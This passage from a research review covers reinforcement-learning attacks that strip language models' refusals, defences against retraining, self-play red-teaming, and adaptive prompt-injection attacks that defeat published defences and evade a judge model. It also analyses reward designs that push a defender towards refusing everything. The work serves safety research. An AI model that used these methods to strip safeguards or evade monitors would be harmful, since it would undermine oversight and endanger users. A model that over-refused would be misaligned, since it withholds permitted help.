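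| Feng and colleagues | Three, with 3 to 8 billion | 4,000 | 12% before, 68% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after RL | 64% before, 42% after supervised fine-tuning, 64% after RL |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Fifteen, with 7 to 20 billion | 1 | For gpt-oss-20b, 13% before and 93% after RL | Usually within a few percent of the original |

In Feng and colleagues' tests, RL made the models somewhat more compliant than supervised fine-tuning did, but its larger advantage was that the models kept more of their abilities. Gentler supervised fine-tuning also preserved more ability, but it achieved less compliance. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it left general ability almost intact but reached only 30% compliance, compared with 79% for RL.

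Liu and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent difference. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 12 and 14 percentage points, hardly changed that of two Qwen models, and raised that of a fifth model. RL lowered the accuracy of one of the Llama models by about 6 points. The supervised models had been trained on answers from a single uncensored model and often kept disclaimers, so better examples might have narrowed the gap in compliance.

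RL probably does less damage because the model learns from its own replies. It only makes some of the replies the model already gives more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards somebody else's wording. Liu and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model from the original. On ordinary tasks, the KL divergence was 0.13 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.02 after RL, even without a KL penalty. Keeping the penalty offered little protection, as it lowered the attack's success on Llama 3 only from 97% to 94%.

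A model that answers every question is dangerous only if it contains dangerous knowledge. Feng and colleagues tested for such knowledge with specialist questions about hazardous subjects, reworded to make the malicious purpose explicit. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 15% to 65% after RL, compared with 52% after the best supervised run. Because the reward measured harmfulness and didn't supply correct answers, most of the knowledge must already have been in the model, and safety training had kept the model from using it.

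The single-prompt result also suggests that refusals on very different topics share some internal mechanisms. After training on the fake news request, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, complied far more often on a test covering 44 categories of harm, including violent crime and terrorism. Russinovich and colleagues then asked Gemma 3 12B, a model from another family, to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 before the same retraining to 5.96 afterwards, and it rated 93% of the requests as less harmful than before. The training seems to have changed how the model assesses harm as well as whether it refuses.

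Russinovich and colleagues compared their method, one-prompt RL, with two ways of editing a model's internals, but not with supervised fine-tuning. Abliteration removes a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing, and TwinBreak deletes parameters linked to safety. The researchers scored each method by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability it preserved. One-prompt RL scored 79%, abliteration 69% and TwinBreak 58%. On gpt-oss-20b, abliteration had a higher success rate than RL on three of five safety tests, but RL's was much higher on the other two.

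In a public summary of the work, Microsoft (2026) says that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many deployments. This is consistent with these results, since most users of a deployed chatbot can't retrain it. Microsoft advises companies that fine-tune a model to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### A developer attacks its own model

OpenAI used the same idea to help decide whether to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that attackers would get past the model's refusals, so they used RL to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. This goes further than reward reversal because it trains dangerous skills as well as willingness to comply.

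The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

For an open-weight release, this is a more useful test than counting refusals because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are gone. But the result depends on how well the company's own team attacks the model, and outsiders can keep attacking it after the release with better training methods than the team had.

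### Training a model to resist retraining

Some developers try to make the weights resistant to tampering. Most of their methods simulate harmful supervised fine-tuning during safety training, then adjust the model so that a real attack works slowly or ruins the model's abilities.

Feng and colleagues retested four such defences, RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM, against four RL algorithms. In one test, the defended models gave harmful replies to between 46% and 86% of requests after the attacks. Models without a defence did so for between 68% and 86%. The defences also had serious side effects. SEAM cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 89% to 36% before any attack.

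Feng and colleagues were promoting their own defence, and they ran the others with default settings. But Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a fifth defence, T-Vaccine. On one dataset, T-Vaccine reduced the success of supervised fine-tuning by 15 percentage points but reduced the success of RL by only 7. On another, it reduced the success of supervised fine-tuning by 6 points, while the success of RL rose slightly.

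They also tested SafeLoRA, which pushes a fine-tuned model's weights back towards a safe region. It lowered the RL-trained model's average harmfulness from 4.96 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. But someone has to apply it after fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can do that, but an attacker working on a downloaded copy will leave it out.

TokenBuncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, exploits RL's need for variety. A model that always gives the same refusal offers GRPO no difference in reward to reinforce. They measure variety by entropy:

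H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over the possible outputs, and p is the probability of each. Entropy (H) is high when the model spreads its probability widely and zero when it is certain. The paper proves that the size of an RL update can't exceed a constant times √H, whatever the reward.

In the example with two replies, H is 0.69 when the model refuses half the time and 0.09 when it refuses 98.2% of the time. The limit on the update falls to about a third of its original size, which still lets an attacker make substantial updates. If the model complies only once in a million attempts, the limit falls to less than half a percent of its original size.

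TokenBuncher therefore uses RL to reward low entropy on harmful prompts and closeness to the model's original behaviour on ordinary ones. A second component adds small random changes to the probabilities of words that the model would almost never use when refusing. These changes have little effect in normal use, but an attacker who pushes the model away from its refusals amplifies them and tends to get gibberish.

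The results were much better than those of the earlier defences. After attacks with all four RL algorithms, none of the three protected models scored above 2% for harmful replies. General ability changed by less than 3 points on every test, and the models could still be trained for harmless tasks. Over-refusal rose slightly. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, down from 98%.

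Feng and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with the specific defence in mind. Longer training, more varied sampling and a reward for raising entropy all left harmful replies at or below about 3%. When the attacker trained on unusual prompts, such as requests wrapped in role-play, the rate rose to 14%. Adding a sample of those prompts to the defender's training brought it back below 1%.

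Supervised fine-tuning remained a problem because it gives the model harmful answers directly, so it doesn't depend on the model producing them first. Attackers who used it before RL could recover harmful behaviour, though the model lost general ability. Feng and colleagues describe their work as a first attempt and expect stronger attacks. Earlier defences had also looked effective until somebody tested them against a different kind of training.

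### Removing knowledge

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, reversing its safety training can't teach it. Russinovich and colleagues may have seen this effect in an image generator. Retraining it on sexual prompts raised its rate of harmful images for such prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that the model may have lacked some of the visual concepts it needed, whereas a language model usually has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing.

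Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous Kimi model's 33%.

Hacking probably draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep. Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specific facts. Even for those subjects, an attacker can train the missing material back in or let the model look it up. Both take more work than reversing a refusal and require the attacker to find the material first.

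### Repairing a stripped model

Reward reversal is not fully symmetrical, since reversing the reward a second time may not make a stripped model safe again. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same 64 prompts on a Llama 3 model that they had already attacked. Its harmful compliance stayed at 96%, while a rating of its general usefulness fell from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. The same method worked on a DeepSeek model that had never had dedicated safety training, cutting harmful compliance from 29% to 0.4%.

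Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training constrains a model only superficially and that simply reversing the reward can't restore that constraint. The failure to restore it may have a narrower explanation. GRPO learns only from replies the model samples, and the attacked model hardly ever refused, so training had almost no refusals to reinforce. The reward also gave partial credit for less harmful replies that weren't refusals. The model may have earned some of that credit by answering badly, which would fit its loss of usefulness.

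Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the training examples supply the refusals. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an agent running an OpenAI model 12 hours to repair a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed by abliteration. The agent wrote its own training conversations and tested one version after another.

| Version of Gemma 4 12B | Harmful help | Refusals of harmless requests |
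|---|---|---|
| Google's release | 26 of 663 judgements | 8 of 348 |
| Stripped | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Repaired | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The repaired model gave less help with harmful requests than Google's own release, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often, exceeding Skye and Eam's limit for such refusals. This was one small experiment, and the final test took its questions from the same two public collections as the agent's practice set. The damage repaired was also different in kind from the damage the RL attack caused in Liu and colleagues' test.

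Repairing safeguards helps someone who wants a safe model but has only a stripped one, or who has weakened a model's safeguards by accident. It does not affect copies held by people who prefer the stripped version.

### No recall after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, add a filter or close an attacker's account when it discovers a problem. Feng and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model loses these options at release. It can publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the old one can keep using and sharing it. The extra training that fixed TokenBuncher's weakness to unusual prompts would have helped only if the developer had thought of those prompts before publishing the weights. Meanwhile, attackers can use every later improvement in RL against the released version.

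Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate the gap as of December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. If these gaps persist, most of what a company can now protect by controlling access will, within a few months, be available in models that anyone can retrain. However, the leading open-weight models are much larger than those in most of these experiments, so retraining them takes far more hardware.

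## 2023 to 2025: Training attacker and defender together

A company that keeps a model's weights private can keep retraining it after release, but it needs new attacks to train on because old ones become less effective as the model learns to resist them. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern with GCG, which attaches a string of odd text to a harmful request. GCG initially drew more harmful replies than the other methods, but it became much less effective after one round of safety training. The strings look so unlike ordinary writing that a model can easily learn to spot them. Training on them also did little to protect the model from attacks in normal language.

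MART lets the attacker adapt as well. Both attacker and target began as copies of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions but given no dedicated safety training. In each of four rounds, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on ones that had already worked. The target answered them, and two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both measures became training examples for the target. Ge and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for both models and left RL to later work.

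On a separate set of attacks written by people, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31% to 5%. But the reward model that scored these answers had also selected the training data. Human judges found a smaller drop, from 17% to 8%. By the fourth round, only about 10% of the attacker's newest prompts still worked, which left too little material for a fifth round. Ge and colleagues thought further progress would need outside attacks, from people or other methods.

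### Red-teaming as a game

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) described the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker earned more when the target's replies were more toxic, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's. Training in this setting aims for a Nash equilibrium rather than the best attack on one particular model. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

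Their experiments show why training against a single fixed opponent works poorly. A defender trained against a fixed attacker beat that attacker easily but lost to an attacker trained in the game, and the same pattern held for an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also very repetitive, and 78% of one attacker's questions were about stealing or killing.

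A model that beats one opponent may lose to the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, so Ma and colleagues kept every model they trained. They trained each new attacker against a mixture of all the defenders so far, and each new defender against a mixture of the attackers, in three-turn conversations. They tracked progress by exploitability, the total that the two sides could still gain if each switched to its best reply to the other. Exploitability is zero at equilibrium, and it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. The true value may be higher, because they relied on RL to find the better replies, and stronger training might have found bigger gains.

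By the end, prompts written by people succeeded about 1% of the time, down from 52%. The trained attacker's follow-up messages still succeeded about 10% of the time. All the models in the game were small, with 3 billion parameters each.

### How refusing everything can win

This game did not reward the defender for being useful. Ma and colleagues measured usefulness separately and found that safety training reduced it, though less so with longer conversations.

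To see where the incentive comes from, suppose the defender gets +1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one, and the attacker gets the opposite. The defender can refuse every request, answer every request, or judge each one and be wrong 5% of the time. The table gives the defender's average reward under this harm-only rule and under a rule that also adds +1 for deciding correctly whether to refuse and −1 for deciding wrongly.

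| Defender's strategy | Harm only, harmful request | Harm only, harmless request | Harm and refusal, harmful request | Harm and refusal, harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Answer everything | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Judge each request | +0.9 | +1 | +1.8 | +1.9 |

Under the harm-only rule, refusing everything never scores worse than the two alternatives, and it scores better than both on harmful requests. The attacker can't counter it, because a refusal is harmless whatever the request. RL will therefore push the defender towards refusing everything.

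When the score also counts refusals, the attacker can hold a defender that refuses everything to 0 by sending harmless requests that look dangerous. A defender that judges each request scores at least 1.8, whatever the attacker does. Both scoring rules are zero-sum, so over-refusal comes from leaving legitimate requests out of the score rather than from the two sides' opposing goals alone.

The attacker still has the narrower job, since it needs to find only one valid failure. Against a defender that errs 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. The defender has to stop all ten and still finish its legitimate tasks. A failure isn't valid if the attacker got an answer by making a harmful request harmless, so the reward has to depend on whether the request kept its meaning.

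MART's helpfulness score was an early guard against over-refusal. When the target flatly refused to write an insulting tweet, its reply scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so MART left it out of the training data. The target's helpfulness still fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, applied the game to a simpler defender, DuoGuard, a classifier that screens messages to and from a chatbot. Every training example is labeled safe or unsafe, so a classifier that flags everything gets all the safe ones wrong. A generator rewrites the examples, often in French, German or Spanish, and is trained to make the classifier mislabel them. The generator's reward is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so the reward is 0.11 when p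 is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%. The classifier then trains on the examples it got wrong.

DuoGuard, a classifier with half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, which is 16 times its size. F1 scores fall both when a classifier misses harmful messages and when it raises false alarms. DuoGuard scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, the test aimed most directly at false alarms, with 82.3 to Llama Guard 3's 88.4.

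Deng and colleagues also prove that the two players converge to a Nash equilibrium when the KL penalty has a suitable weight. The proof assumes that each player can adopt any probability distribution and find its best reply exactly. Neural networks trained on samples can do neither, so the result describes an idealized version of the training.

### A guarantee at equilibrium

Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025, returned to chatbots and trained both roles with RL at the same time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a different group from the one behind *HarmRLVR*, begin with a theorem about this game:

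min over π_A, max over π_D: E[r(x, y)]

The attacker π_A writes a prompt x, the defender π_D writes a reply y, and a reward model gives a score r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1 and any safe reply scores at least 0. A bare refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Under these assumptions, a defender at Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every possible prompt.

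The proof assumes that, at equilibrium, one prompt still draws an unsafe reply. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it has a better strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The guarantee also covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the proof requires only that it could send them.

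However, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Chatbots normally draw their replies at random, and then the argument shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If safe replies to some prompt score 0.5, a defender could give an unsafe reply a third of the time and still average 0. The argument fully rules out unsafe replies only where refusal is the best safe reply. "Safe" also means scored as safe by the reward model, so a harmful reply that the reward model fails to detect doesn't count against the defender.

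The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues make clear. RL improves each player gradually, using only the prompts it samples, so the attacker may never find some existing weaknesses. Each change in one player also alters the problem facing the other, so the two can cycle through strategies without settling. Liu and colleagues' practical version also adds rewards that aren't zero-sum, such as one for keeping to the required format. They interpret these as limits on the strategies each player may use, and the theorem still holds for a game with such limits.

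### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as attacker and defender. Each round begins with a request from a public collection, and half of the requests are harmful. A harmful request might ask for a program that deletes government files, while its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones. The model receives the attacker's instructions in its prompt, reasons privately, and rewrites the request. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent and a harmless one look suspicious.

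The same model then gets the defender's instructions and the rewritten request, but not the attacker's reasoning. It reasons privately again and replies. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

The defender is scored by the harm-and-refusal rule in the table above, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If each part of the rule is worth 1, answering the disguised harmful request gives the defender −2 and the attacker +2. Refusing the suspicious-looking harmless request gives both 0, which is better for the attacker than the −2 it would get if the defender answered properly. The attacker also earns a bonus when its rewriting keeps a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless. Training then updates the shared weights on both roles. Liu and colleagues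 found it important to normalize the advantages separately for each role, since the same weights learn from opposite rewards.

They trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and compared self-play to training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Some versions also included supervised training on ordinary conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are public collections of attacks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose the tested model's answer over GPT-4o's.

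| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

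The defender trained alone soon became almost perfect against its training attacks, but it did much worse than the self-play model on attacks from other sources. Both kinds of training made the model worse at conversation unless the training mix included ordinary conversations, so self-play itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training because the model also had to write the attacks.

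The 37% rate of harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks is far above the theorem's zero. Self-play also gave limited protection against X-Teaming, an attack planned over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell only from 76% to 66%.

Self-play also helped the attacker by making its attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. Curiosity-driven attackers got their variety from an explicit reward for novelty. In self-play, a tactic brings less reward once the defender has learned to resist it, so training pushes the attacker toward other tactics.

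Results for Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. Harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but the win rate also fell, from 24.7% to 21.4%, and the model answered 93.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.4%. Without private reasoning it answered only 53% of them, even though the reward still penalized wrong refusals. Such a penalty evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal if the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

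### Dropping the zero-sum reward

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because an attacker that is rewarded whenever the defender does badly can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. Under Self-RedTeam's rule, for instance, gibberish in reply to a harmful request would count as harmless but not as a refusal. The defender would get 0 instead of +2, and the attacker would gain the difference without obtaining any harmful help.

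Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse, which is the failure a developer wants to find. When the original request is harmful, the defender tries to deflect it by offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker tries to get a compliant answer. When the request is harmless, the defender tries to comply and the attacker tries to get a deflection. Gibberish meets neither goal. A rewritten request that changes the original meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

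AdvGame also gives the attacker and defender separate weights. Paulus and colleagues argue that a defender that can write harmful attacks when told to is already unsafe. A judge model picks the better of two replies, because the researchers expect its comparisons to be more reliable than its numerical scores.

In the idealized form of this game, the defender's best reply to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. The attacker matters in practice because the defender learns only from the prompts it receives.

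The next table compares the methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. PAIR is an attack in which a language model repeatedly refines its prompt against the target, and Arena-Hard scores answers to difficult user questions. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge from Liu and colleagues, so the figures don't match those in the previous table.

| Model and training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | PAIR success rate | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard score |
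|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 69.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 37.2% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 8.5% | 7.2% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 58.6% | 42.5% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 23.7% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 6.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models much safer without lowering their Arena-Hard scores. But the Llama model still over-refused, failing to answer 30% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The Qwen rows are probably the fairer comparison between the methods, because Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves, and it refused far more harmless requests than the version Liu and colleagues reported.

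The new attacker reward accounts for only part of the gain. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam, which kept numerical scores and used GRPO, gave harmful replies to 22.3% of the WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen, about half of Self-RedTeam's 41.1%. But AdvGame also had a larger judge and far more computing power. Its runs could last 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type.

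Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the full method one at a time. When the attacker learned only the required format, and not how to attack better, harmful replies to WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Scoring replies singly instead of in pairs raised them to 30.8%. The full method generates its training examples with a running average of each model's recent versions, and using the latest version instead raised harmful replies to 49.5%. An adapting attacker helped, but a reliable judge and stable training helped more. On HarmBench, freezing the attacker raised harmful replies only slightly, from 4.7% to 5.1%.

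Training a defender this way also produces an attacker that works on other models. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker got harmful help from the original Qwen model on 56% of HarmBench requests, about as often as specialized attack methods did. Against the defender it had trained against, it succeeded on 11%. Paulus and colleagues recommend restricting such attackers to authorized testing, and OpenAI later trained GPT-Red by self-play for that purpose.

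## Late 2025 to mid-2026: Trained attackers against published defences

AdvGame's defender resisted most attacks from the attacker it had trained with. But someone else can build a new attacker after the defender is finished, and few published defences had been tested against one. Their developers had usually tested them against fixed collections of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

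In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The team used four kinds of attack. In the RL attack, a model without safety training made five attempts in a row, seeing the target's reply and a score after each, and the team trained it on the results with GRPO. In the search attack, a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks found so far, but its weights stayed fixed. The gradient attack used the target's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed to beat the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

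The table shows the results of the search against seven defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The tests come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles emails, bookings and messages, some of which contain planted instructions. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo. The search could make up to 800 queries per case, and the last column excludes cases where it failed.

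| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
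| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Neither made much difference. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are detectors that screen text for planted instructions. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

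MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions for them probably came from the material it read. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details. With those details, it planted instructions that applied only during the real run.

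Training the model itself gave no better protection. Meta-SecAlign is a Llama model that Meta trained to ignore planted instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96%.

The team used RL to attack four other defences. The attacks succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt, and on 100% against circuit breakers. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains models to resist prompt injection. The fourth defence, Data Sentinel, has a detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted material, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The RL attack got past it every time and made the target do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

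These results don't show whether RL is better than search, because Nasr and colleagues didn't report both against the same defence. They compared RL directly only with the gradient attack, which succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. The RL attacker's score also included the probability the target assigned to the desired output, which outsiders may not have access to. This let the attacker measure progress before any attack had worked. It sometimes raised the score without a real success, for example by repeating a phrase until the target was likely to echo it, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

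Hundreds of people together did better than one search program on the 29 AgentDojo cases that both attempted. At least one person succeeded on every case, while search succeeded on 69%. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than search.

### Judging a defence by attackers who know it

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works and have plenty of computing power. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since the nineteenth century. The developer has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can then look for what it fails to cover. A fixed set of attacks can't test for those gaps, and developers who build a defence around known attacks may have fitted it to the test. A weak or poorly informed attacker's low success rate may reflect the attacker's limits rather than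 the strength of the defence.

One objection is that real attackers don't have unlimited queries. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, which describes an attacker called RL-Hammer, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a company may notice so many hostile queries and ban the account. Someone who plants text in a stranger's email also doesn't normally see how the stranger's assistant responds, although they could practise on their own account. Nasr and colleagues say they set out to measure whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break.

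Their figures still give some idea of the effort required. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was more resistant. The search found no successful attack within 800 queries in 19% to 53% of cases, and successful searches took a median of 38 to 110 queries. In the published results of the human competition, at most 1.4% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded in each challenge.

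A limit on queries could therefore protect GPT-5 Mini in many cases, but it would have to be very strict to protect Gemini. An attacker may be able to avoid the limit by developing attacks on another model and using only the finished ones on the target. This works only if the attacks transfer between models, which Wen and colleagues tested.

### Learning from an easier target

RL-Hammer starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trains it to rewrite an attacker's goal as a planted instruction. A program rewards the attacking model only if the target then takes the intended action with the right details. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against well-defended models.

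Plain GRPO fails against the harder model because success is so rare that almost every group of attacks earns identical rewards. Training on an easy target first didn't solve the problem, because the attacker specialized too much in beating it. But partway through that training, the attacker sometimes found attacks that also worked on the harder model.

Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against an easy and a hard target at the same time, rewarding each attack by the fraction of targets it beat. Suppose that in a group of eight attacks, four fail completely (reward 0), three beat only the easy target (0.5) and one beats both (1). The advantages are −0.90 for each failure, 0.54 for each partial success and 1.98 for the attack that beats both. The attacker can thus learn from the easy target while success on the hard one is still rare, and training strongly favours attacks that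 work on both.

They also removed the KL penalty, because even a weak one reduced success noticeably. The attacks remained readable without it.

The table shows how often each trained attacker succeeded on InjecAgent, a set of tests in which an agent has one tool for the user's task and one that the attacker wants it to use. Each attacker was trained against the model named in its row and an easy-to-attack Llama model. Handwritten attacks had a success rate of at most 5% on each of these five models.

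| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy model only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 11% | 0% | 4% | 11% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% | 45% |

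Attackers trained on one model sometimes worked very well on another. An attacker trained only on the small Meta-SecAlign model succeeded against the large one 99% of the time. But almost no attacks transferred to GPT-5, and even an attacker trained on GPT-5 Mini never succeeded against it. Anyone who wanted to attack GPT-5 this way had to send it the training queries, which gave OpenAI a chance to notice.

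InjecAgent is also an easy setting for attackers, since the agent has only two tools to choose from. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those rates are closer to the maximum than they look, because the agents completed the same actions only 63% and 40% of the time when the user openly asked for them.

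Each training run usually settled on a single template that worked for almost any goal, though different runs found different templates. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for variety, the attacker earned it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant questions, while the underlying attack stayed the same. This repetition should make attacks easier to detect, and a language model judge flagged 85% of them. After the researchers added a reward for evading that judge, the judge flagged none, and the attacks still succeeded 97% of the time.

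*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later paper on defending agents, describes a case where RL-Hammer failed. The user asks an agent to open a recipe page that contains a request to send $500 to a stranger. Both an undefended Llama model and the defended version ignored the original, handwritten request. After training, RL-Hammer succeeded against the undefended model but not the defended one. This single example is weak evidence of how the defence would do in general.

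### Exploring when success is rare

RL-Hammer needs an easy target that shares weaknesses with the hard one. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) designed *PISmith* to learn from the hard target alone. They found that plain GRPO fails against a strong defence even when a few attacks succeed, because mode collapse sets in before the attacker finds an attack that works widely. TokenBuncher deliberately creates a similar condition in a model to prevent retraining, but here it arises from the attacker's own training.

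PISmith rewards the attacker for entropy only when entropy falls below a set level, because a constant reward would push the attacker towards random text. The reward shrinks as more attacks succeed.

PISmith also multiplies the advantages of successful attacks, and phases out this extra weight as success becomes common. In standard GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the failures together carry as much weight as the successes. Yin and colleagues argue that a success deserves more because it reveals a weakness in the defence, whereas a failure only rules out one wording.

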